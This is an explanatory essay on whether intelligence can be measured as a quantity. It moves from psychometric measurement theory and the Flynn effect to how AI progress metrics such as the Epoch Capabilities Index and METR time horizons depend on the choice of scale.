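Ben + worked example ≥ Carl + verbal hint

Adding the two lines puts Ben and the verbal hint on both sides, where they cancel, and leaves

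Ana + worked example ≥ Carl + picture

This is a prediction about a case we haven't looked at yet. If Carl with the picture does better than Ana with the worked example, then the results can't be a sum of ability and help, whatever numbers we assign to each. Luce and Tukey proved that if the ranking passes tests like this one and meets some technical conditions, ability and help both have scales with equal steps.

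This answers the claim that only things we can physically combine can be measured. However, the theorem leaves the zero point arbitrary. The same ranking also fits a rule in which ability multiplies help instead of adding to it, so passing the tests would not give "twice as able" a meaning.

Michell regards the theory as perhaps the most important development in measurement since 1901, but found that it had inspired only a few experiments. Another psychologist, Norman Cliff, blamed the difficult mathematics and the problem of error. Pupils have good and bad days, so some of the theory's predictions would fail even if ability were a quantity.

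The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, allows for such days by predicting probabilities:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the pupil's ability is one unit higher, and to 88 per cent if it is two units higher. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. If one group of pupils' advantage over another varies between questions by more than chance allows, this model is wrong for that test.

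*Scientific Measurement*, a reply to Michell by supporters of the Rasch model, argues that a Rasch analysis tests whether one variable dominates the answers, whereas adding up marks assumes that one does.

The test is real, but passing it proves less than the supporters hope. The model's unit is a change in the odds of answering correctly, and equal steps in those odds need not be equal steps in mathematical ability. The equal steps also come entirely from the pattern of mistakes. If pupils never slipped or guessed, each would pass every question up to some difficulty and fail all the harder ones, and the answers would give only a ranking.

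In later work, Michell gives an example in which the Rasch model seems to fit something that is not a quantity. A scale of "functional independence" lists twelve abilities that old people tend to lose in order, from climbing stairs to bowel control. Other researchers reported that data from the scale fit the model. But Michell argued that losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, not different amounts of a single quantity called independence. He thinks the same is true of mathematics, because harder questions require different knowledge from easy ones.

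The best answer to this comes from the philosopher Larroulet Philippi in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* Michell treats an ability as just a list of things a person can do. If so, an ability often can't even be used to rank people, because two people may lose their capacities in different orders, and then neither is more independent than the other. But most researchers who build such models think of an ability as a hidden cause of performance, and a cause can be a quantity even if its effects differ in kind. An iron bar in a forge first expands and later glows red, but a single quantity, temperature, rises throughout.

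### How temperature became a quantity

Medieval followers of Aristotle denied that heat could be a quantity. Larroulet Philippi cites their argument that two hot bodies brought together don't make a greater heat, whereas two lengths make a greater length. They were right that hot bodies don't combine this way, but heat can still be a quantity.

The first instruments, the thermoscopes of the early 1600s, showed only whether something was warmer or colder than before. Many of them also responded to atmospheric pressure. Makers removed that error by sealing the tube, and they marked the levels for melting ice and boiling water as two fixed points. They divided the distance between these points into equal degrees, but nobody knew whether equal distances on the glass were equal steps in temperature. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at both fixed points differ by several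 degrees in between, and there was no independent measure of temperature to show which was right.

Physicists solved this problem by connecting temperature to other quantities. In the 18th century Joseph Black distinguished it from heat, having noticed that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. In the mid-19th century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the physics of engines. An ideal engine takes in heat at a high temperature and gives off less heat at a low one, and the ratio of those amounts equals the ratio of the two temperatures. This is true whatever the engine is made of. Since then, "twice as hot" has had a meaning that doesn't depend on whether a thermometer contains mercury or alcohol, or on where someone chose to put zero.

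Larroulet Philippi explains that confidence that temperature is a quantity grew over centuries, as instruments improved and predictions based on their readings came true. No single test established it. Some psychologists find this history encouraging and say that no attribute in science was "born quantitative". Michell replies that temperature's success doesn't imply that everything we can rank will turn out to be a quantity.

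Both are right, so the question is whether intelligence has an equivalent of Thomson's engine, a law that connects it to other quantities regardless of the test used. Larroulet Philippi concedes that most human attributes have no such theory yet, and leaves it to the optimists to produce one. Even if they did, intelligence might be like temperature, which has a true zero but can't be added across objects. Altman's total for the whole world would need a quantity that can be added, more like heat.

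### When human intelligence seemed to be rising

Intelligence seemed to be growing in the world before AI. People's scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the 20th century. Ordinary IQs don't show the rise, because publishers keep resetting the average to 100, but it appears when people take an old test and their scores are compared with the original sample's. The political scientist James Flynn documented this rise, now called the Flynn effect, systematically in the 1980s, first in the United States and then in other countries.

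Two large meta-analyses found that IQ scores rose by about three points per decade, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021), a Danish study. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) reports that the rise averaged seven or eight points per decade in some countries. Gains in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, have been about twice as large as those in crystallised intelligence, which is closer to learned knowledge.

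A gain of three points per decade adds up to 30 points in a century. Taken literally, this means an average person at the start of the century would score 70 by the standards of its end, below about 98 per cent of people. Hardly anyone believes that half of all adults a century ago were that slow, so the rise in scores must reflect something besides intelligence.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) compared generations on five intelligence tests to check whether the tests were measurement invariant, meaning that people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score whatever their generation. If a test is invariant, a rise in the ability should raise the score on each part in proportion to that part's loading. If ability rises by 10 units, a part with a loading of 0.8 should go up by 8 and a part with a loading of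 0.4 by 4. If the first part instead goes up by only 2 and the second by 8, something specific to the second part must have contributed, such as greater familiarity with that type of puzzle.

Wicherts and colleagues found that the tests were not fully invariant, so a rise in the underlying abilities alone could not explain the gains. Even so, better schooling and nutrition may well have made people better at some kinds of thinking. But as Beaujean (2014) put it, comparing two generations' average scores provides only prima facie evidence about the size and nature of the change.

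More recent data make it look even less likely that intelligence is a single rising quantity. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) followed Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. From 1992 to 2007, their scores rose on all twelve parts of a test, with gains ranging from 0.39 points a year for letter sequences to 2.37 for verbal arithmetic. But scores on verbal analogies fell by 0.30 points a year between 1992 and 2016. The samples were small, with about 200 people or fewer. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) found that in Austria from 2005 to 2018, scores rose while the correlations between abilities, the basis of *g*, weakened.

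In some places the rise has stopped or reversed. A review cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and a wider synthesis counted 13 countries on four continents. Changes in the tests don't explain all of this. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population-Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) found a fall in German students' fluid reasoning that passed the test of invariance.

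Researchers now mostly describe the Flynn effect as a set of changes that differ by country, period and ability. According to the study of the WAIS-5, a widely used adult test, higher scores don't mean that younger generations are "smarter" in practice. Anyone in the 1980s who had extended the trend in Norwegian scores to today in a straight line would have got the direction wrong.

The effect is also a problem for AI scales based on human performance. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, rate a task's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could do it. If each level means that a tenth as many people can do the task, a task that one person in 100 can do is at level 2, and a task that one in 10,000 can do is at level 4. They point out that many units, including the metre, began as a consensus, and see no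 reason in principle why intelligence couldn't have a unit too. Their scale gives "human level" a much clearer meaning than a comparison with a few graduate students does. But it measures how rare an ability is, which can change while the task stays the same. If schooling improves and ten times as many people can do a level 4 task, the task drops to level 3, and an AI system that can barely do it seems to have become less capable.

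### The objection applied to AI companies

On 2 December 2026, the writer Mike Brock directed Michell's objection at the AI industry in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in his newsletter Notes from the Circus. Brock does not define intelligence, but he argues that, whatever it is, the assumption that it comes in quantities "has never been earned".

Brock first criticizes Altman's claim in *Three Observations* about the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase that has no meaning without a scale of equal steps. He then criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who described GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, and expected straight trend lines to lead to human-level AI by 2027. Brock doubts that the changes a child goes through between school grades are distances along a single line,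 even though the grades are evenly spaced in years. He also rejects defining intelligence by profit, a definition that makes intelligence a quantity only because money is one.

Brock is right about the burden of proof. Psychologists have had human subjects, large samples and a century to work with, and they still can't show that an IQ of 130 is as far above 115 as 115 is above 100. A company that speaks of units of intelligence should be able to say what evidence it has that psychologists lacked.

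Brock's title goes further than his argument. The claim that intelligence is a quantity may be unproven and still be true, and Michell thinks experiments should settle it. Brock's own example shows why the difference between unproven and false matters. He notes that on the Mohs scale corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. He could not know this unless hardness were a quantity as well as a ranking, and intelligence may be one too.

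Spearman and Fechner were putting numbers on minds before there were electronic computers. The assumption that intelligence is a quantity therefore can't have started with computational functionalism, which identifies a mind with the computations it carries out, although Brock traces it there. Michell attributes the assumption to an old belief that everything real is measurable and to the demand for useful tests, which three million children a year were taking by 1922. The second explanation also fits companies that sell AI by the token fairly well.

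The objection also leaves many forecasts intact because they don't depend on intelligence being a quantity. Aschenbrenner's grades would work as a ranking if each model could do nearly everything the previous one could and more. In an earlier essay, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), Brock wanted people who warn of machines with vastly more intelligence than ours to specify what the machines could do, and how that would give them power over people who oppose them. Those details would be more useful to a forecaster than deciding whether intelligence is a quantity.

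## Reading AI capability scores and the shape of their trends

A graph of AI progress plots a capability score against time. Whether the line is straight, flattens or curves upwards depends partly on the models and partly on the score. AI researchers use several scores, and the size of a step on them is often as much a matter of convention as with IQ.

### Percentages

The simplest score is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. It measures the number of tasks solved on a ratio scale, so a model that scores 40 per cent has solved twice as many as one that scores 20, but it does little more than rank models by ability. The percentage also depends on how hard the tasks are, so it isn't the model's share of all ability in a subject. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78 per cent on practice problems for an American school mathematics competition and 19 per cent on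 FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder.

Equal gains in percentage points also need not be equal improvements. Raising a model's score from 50 to 60 per cent removes a fifth of its failures, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent removes half. Someone who has to find and correct the model's mistakes may well value the second gain more, even though it looks a tenth as large on a graph.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. By then the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The trend line for a single benchmark therefore flattens whether or not AI progress has slowed.

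### Elo ratings and the strengths beneath them

Chess ratings have no maximum. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If we ignore draws, a player with a 100-point lead in Elo rating has a 64 per cent chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point lead is the favourite by ten to one. Elo is an interval scale because these predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change them.

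The Elo rating is derived from a more basic measure, the strength that the Bradley-Terry model gives each player. The odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. The Elo rating is the base-10 logarithm of this strength, multiplied by 400 and shifted by a constant. Strength has a true zero, because a player with no strength never wins. "Twice as strong" also has a clear meaning, which is having twice the odds against any given opponent.

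Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points every two years. Its rating grows linearly, but its strength grows exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every two years, by 10 in eight years and by 100 in sixteen. Both descriptions fit the same games. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) makes this point about papers that contrast the supposedly linear improvement of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

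The choice affects a well-known argument against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing capacity behind it. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in measures of protein folding and weather prediction. He invites opponents to propose other metrics that rise exponentially, and writes that nobody has offered a plausible one.

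For chess and Go, the Bradley-Terry strengths are such a metric, and they come from the same results as the ratings he uses. Any doubt that winning odds measure intelligence applies equally to their logarithm. So the evidence from games doesn't show whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly.

Winning odds also can't show how much stronger one player is when that player wins every game. If a program beats a human champion in all of 1,000 games, no finite estimate of its strength fits the results best. The program could be a thousand or a million times as strong as the champion, and only games against stronger opponents could show which. The odds don't apply outside the game either, because a task such as preparing a tax return has no opponent.

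### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies a similar idea to benchmarks by treating each one as an opponent of a certain difficulty. The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has one parameter, its capability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is the same as in the Rasch model, except that its steepness can vary between benchmarks.

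Suppose three models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 are tested on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140. If the benchmark's discrimination is 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 27, 50 and 73 per cent. If it is 0.2, the formula predicts 12, 50 and 88 per cent. The higher discrimination separates these three models more clearly but makes the benchmark less useful for models much weaker or stronger than them.

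Epoch AI uses only the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing those scores. The main task is to connect the 41 benchmarks through models that took more than one. An old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, but if a third model took both kinds, its results show how much harder the hard tests are. The index can therefore keep comparing models after any single benchmark stops being useful.

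The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, but it could have assigned them 0 and 1. That change would rescale every difficulty to match, make every discrimination 20 times as large, and leave the predicted scores the same. GPT-5 is therefore not "15 per cent more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

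It is harder to decide whether equal steps on the index mean equal amounts of capability, because the size of the steps depends on the assumed curve. On a benchmark with a logistic curve, going from 50 to 73 per cent is as large a step as going from 73 to 88. With a Cauchy curve, which is also S-shaped but approaches 0 and 100 per cent more slowly, the second step is nearly twice as large as the first. Both curves put the models in the same order, and results on one benchmark could never show which is right.

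Forty-one overlapping benchmarks provide more information, but only on the assumption that they all follow the same curve, shifted or stretched. No theory explains why a programming test and a test of scientific knowledge should follow the same curve. Without that assumption, only the order of the models is reliable. *Artificiality's First Exam* raises this objection to inferred scores in general. Replacing one reasonable curve with another would probably change the gaps between neighbouring models more than the broad trend.

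According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The rate for models without this step was 6 points a year. Among OpenAI's models, o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scores 136.6, and o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.1.

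Epoch AI is somewhat inconsistent about what its index measures. On its page about interpreting scores, Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into the percentages a model with that value should get on each benchmark, which is the safest way to use the index. But on the same page, it describes a steep benchmark as one where "a little extra intelligence goes a long way", which treats points on the index as amounts of intelligence.

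In November 2026, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also reports that Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI has about doubled since that period. This comparison assumes that a point gained near the top of the scale represents the same increase in capability as a point gained lower down. Outsiders can't fully check the rest of the case for METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

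### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

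probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

For a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.9, the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success on two-hour tasks, 65 per cent on one-hour tasks and 35 per cent on four-hour tasks. The curve uses the same formula as the ECI, with the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability.

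The hours in a time horizon are the time human professionals need, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. The professionals also know nothing about the project in advance, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and somebody familiar with the work would be faster.

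METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks, and says that for many of those tasks the time a human needs was guessed rather than measured.

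In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 were eight hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its fitting method, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of older models by less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR added that model in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

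Another problem is that the curve has only one slope, so it can't fit a model's results on short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) points out that a model that improves on very hard tasks, where it has a 20 per cent chance of success, can therefore end up with a shorter 80 per cent horizon. Success on the hard tasks flattens the fitted curve, which then predicts more failures on easy tasks.

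*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November 2026. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

### Levels set by the human population

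Time horizons are based on the working time of experts. The levels that Romero and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, give to tasks are based instead on how rare an ability is among all people. As a formula,

level = −log_B (share of the world's population that could do it)

where B is the base, or how many times fewer people succeed with each extra level. If one person in 1,000 can do a task, it is at level 3 with a base of 10 but at level 2 with a base of 32.

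Nobody has tested the world's population, so language models estimate what share of it would answer a question correctly. Given a question, a description of the people who answered it and their success rate, the models predict the success rate for another population. Romero and colleagues checked this by giving the models one subgroup's test results, such as those of younger people, and having them predict the results of everyone who took the test.

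On a public test of reasoning, the predictions had an average error of only three or four percentage points, compared with about seven for the subgroup's own rate. On an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The predictions for the school test had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, while the subgroups' own rates had a correlation of about 0.83. So the unadjusted subgroup rates would have been better for that test, at least for ranking the questions.

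The levels were also very uneven. The scheme covers 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and its original version assumed a base of 10 for all of them. The estimated base was about 32 for the volume of material a task involves, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but close to 1 for comprehension. A base near 1 means that almost as many people succeed at a high level as at a low one. For one group of social abilities, the estimate implied that more people succeed at higher levels, probably because there were too few questions at those levels. Using a separate base for each ability would at least make a given level represent the same rarity across abilities.

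The scale will be of limited use for tracking AI from now on. With a base of 10, a task that only one of the world's eight billion people can do is just under level 10, and a task that nobody can do has no finite level.

### Steady on one scale, explosive on another

The ECI rises roughly in a straight line, while time horizons rise exponentially. Forecasters might expect gradual improvement if they see only the ECI, or explosive growth if they see only time horizons.

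The ECI and time horizons show nearly the same trend. Metavert reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, or 1.6 and 3.3 doublings a year. The ECI rose 6 and 14 points a year in those periods, which is about 4 points per doubling in both. If each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 4 points, a straight line on the index is an exponential curve in hours. The connection is close enough that *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate horizons for newer models.

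Doublings seem to track capability better than hours do. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, added 426 minutes. If hours measured amounts of capability, that one step would outweigh all earlier progress in AI, from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both models would describe it that way. Counted in doublings, the step is 1.3, while getting from one minute to 293 minutes takes 8.2.

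A combination lock shows how exponential growth in time horizons could arise. Suppose a person tries one combination a second. A lock with three dials takes up to 17 minutes, a lock with four takes nearly three hours, and a lock with five takes more than a day. If a machine learns to handle one more dial every year, it improves steadily, but the time a person would need to open the same locks grows exponentially. If people generally slow down like this as tasks get harder, exponential growth in time horizons partly reflects how people work. The bits in C-test ONE are more like dials because they are based on the logarithm of search effort.

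Hours may still be the better unit for some purposes. Employers pay for working time, so a machine that does a day's work is worth more to them than one that does an hour's, regardless of how the tasks differ in difficulty. But a unit that suits one question doesn't necessarily measure capability in general.

Equal steps in the logarithm of task time aren't necessarily equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although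 both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at an even pace, its time horizon would rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then more slowly.

That can explain a spurt but not the whole trend, because horizons have kept growing far beyond 30 minutes. METR considers the growth exponential. For models released up to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it saw no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there are very different. These findings support an exponential trend in hours, but they don't show that hours are amounts of capability.

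### The speed-up of 2024

Smoothly stretching a graph's scale doesn't change the ratio between the speeds just before and just after a sharp bend. Over a very small part of the scale, the stretching acts like multiplication by a constant, so both speeds are multiplied by the same amount. The ECI's rate rose by a factor of 2.3, and the rate at which time horizons double rose by a factor of about 2.1. We should expect this rough agreement if each measure is a smooth stretching of the other.

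This looks like strong evidence that AI progress became about twice as fast in 2024. Critics of both graphs suspect instead that the scales themselves bend at about the same point, because the tests changed when the models did.

Many of the new benchmarks from that time focused on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were best at. If the organisers of the decathlon replaced some of the throwing events with sprints just as a generation of fast runners arrived, the winning totals would jump, partly because the runners were better athletes and partly because the total now measured something different. A single index of capability can shift in the same way without anyone intending it, because people design benchmarks to separate the models they expect to test.

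Time horizons could have a similar bend. METR's shortest tasks are mostly single steps, and the longer ones require many steps in a row. Suppose a model's success rate per step rises from 98 to 99 per cent. Its chances on a one-step task barely change, but on a 50-step task where every step has to succeed, they rise from 36 to 61 per cent. Long tasks therefore separate models more sharply, but METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together. Steady improvement per step could then look slow while models are mastering the short tasks and fast once they reach the long ones.

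This is a serious possibility but not an established fact. The bend may be an artefact if the graph is meant to show the error rate per step. But if it is meant to show which whole tasks a model can finish, the sharp rise from 36 to 61 per cent is real, and anyone relying on the model would notice it. A bend in 2024 also can't explain a further speed-up after October 2025, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right.

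More broadly, the critics argue that no existing measure puts AI capability on a true interval scale, so a graph of it has no proper y-axis. They hope that AI may one day have an equivalent of thermodynamics, but they don't expect it soon. Until then, they think the numbers can rank models roughly, and people should argue about specific effects, such as the number of cyberattacks, rather than about AI in general.

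### What survives a change of scale

Even if capability scores only rank models, they support some useful statements about time. Epoch AI ranks OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, below o3, from April 2025, and the margins of error don't overlap. OpenAI therefore needed four months to get from the level of o1 to the level of o3, and this holds on every scale that keeps the two in that order. A ranking can't show whether those four months brought more progress than the previous four, because that depends on the size of each step.

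Rescaling a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth. If a measure goes 1, 2, 4, 8, its logarithm to base 2 goes 0, 1, 2, 3. Rescaling can also remove faster-than-exponential growth. A measure whose logarithm goes 1, 4, 9, 16 eventually outgrows every exponential, but the logarithm itself grows only as the square of time.

Ord shows that growth to infinity by a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity, does survive taking the logarithm. Suppose a capability score equals 1 divided by the number of years left until 2040. The score is 1 a year before, 10 about five weeks before and 100 about four days before, and it rises without limit as the date approaches. Its logarithm to base 10 is 0, 1 and 2 at the same moments. The logarithm rises far more slowly, but it also passes every finite value before 2040.

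Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Only similar measures must agree about a singularity. A score with a maximum, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, is not similar to a score without one.

His example is the average time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose a system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and the rate falls by one percentage point a year. At first it fails once every 10 tasks on average. After nine years it fails once in 100, after nine and a half years once in 200, and after ten years never. The average number of tasks between failures has gone to infinity, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes, and its success rate has risen evenly from 90 to 100 per cent over the same period.

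Physicists once had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the edge of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The description also contained an infinity at the centre, which a change of coordinates does not remove.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, however long they were. The system might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. So a forecast that time horizons will become infinite in a certain year could come true without anything that deserves to be called an intelligence explosion.

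The surviving property also helps little in reading a graph, because no finite set of points can establish it. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If that pattern continued forever, the measure would still be finite on every date, even though it looks like the start of a rise to infinity. Arguing for a singularity therefore requires explaining what drives the growth, not just showing that a line bends upwards.

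According to Thorstad, a singularity hypothesis has to name the quantity that is growing, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this will lead to a break in human history. To show why the choice of quantity matters, he points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

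He argues that anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what kind of intelligence could have grown so much. They also have to explain why more of it would proportionally increase the ability to design better AI, or bring the almost unlimited powers people expect of a superintelligence. This demand is reasonable even if his evidence from chess ratings is weak, because without these explanations someone can take the rapid growth from one measure and the impressive consequences from another.

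Whether a trend is accelerating depends on whether we measure its growth in amounts or percentages. A measure that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 gains a larger amount each time, but its percentage growth stays at 100% at each step. Thorstad notes that people usually mean percentage growth when they say "accelerating", and by that standard an exponential trend isn't accelerating. Percentage growth makes sense only on a ratio scale, and the ECI isn't one, so we can't use this standard to judge whether the ECI is accelerating.

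### Checks for a graph of AI progress

The quickest check is to redraw the graph with a different vertical axis, using the logarithm of hours instead of hours, or the odds of success instead of percentages. If a conclusion such as "progress is exploding" or "progress is levelling off" disappears in the new graph, it depended on the scale, and anyone who draws that conclusion has to defend the choice of scale. If the graph has a bend, it also needs to be checked for a change in the set of tests at the same time. If the tests did change, the trend needs to be recomputed with only the tasks that models took both before and after the change.

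Errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task affect the length of models' time horizons more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles too, and the doubling time stays the same.

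A forecast of how quickly horizons grow is therefore more reliable than a forecast that some model will reach 40 hours. However, an error that increases with task length would still distort the growth rate. If the people who attempted the longest tasks were also the most skilled, a 16-hour task might take an average professional 32 hours, while a one-minute task still took a minute. Horizons would then be growing about 10 per cent faster, in doublings per year, than METR's figures indicate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

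The scores at the top of the graph, which belong to the newest models, are especially doubtful because few tasks are suitable for measuring them. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its true score could be barely above Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours or more than thirteen times as high. A line drawn through the last two points would give very different forecasts in those two cases.

Finally, readers can compare a chart's axis label with the tasks behind it. METR's November 2026 update included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. The label "length of software task completed" would be accurate for most of METR's earlier data, but "intelligence" would also cover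 the judgement work that the models did badly.

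## Adding intelligence up across copies, speed and people

A capability score describes one AI system, however many copies of it are running. Two copies of a model that take the same exam get about the same mark, and it makes no sense to add the marks together. But two copies can finish two different exams in the time one copy needs to finish one.

Copies can also improve an answer if somebody can tell which answer is right. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are random, ten copies working separately will produce at least one correct solution 97 per cent of the time. But if it always fails on the same 70 per cent of problems, ten copies solve no more than one does.

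Real models are somewhere in between. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its limit. Extra copies should help with that third, which would raise its success rate from about a half to about two thirds. They would raise it further only if GPT-5 was close to solving some of the tasks it always failed.

### Speed, number and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. *Superintelligence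 5*, a reading group's notes on the book, compares the three to a baker who bakes faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones.

The speed of minds and their number are both easy to multiply, but the effects differ. In the notes' example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A group needs work that divides into parts, and its members have to spend time communicating. A fast mind can do the parts one after another, so it can do most of what a group of similar minds can. Groups do have one advantage, according to the notes, because their members know different things and try different approaches. Copies of a single model have less of this advantage than people do.

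It isn't clear what multiplying quality would mean. *Superintelligence 5* says as much, and the problems with IQ and capability scores are the reason.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined all three in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, and each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

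The claim about Nobel Prize winners requires only a ranking in each field. The number of copies and their speed can be multiplied together. A million copies at ten times human speed do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, and at a hundred times human speed they do as much as 100 million.

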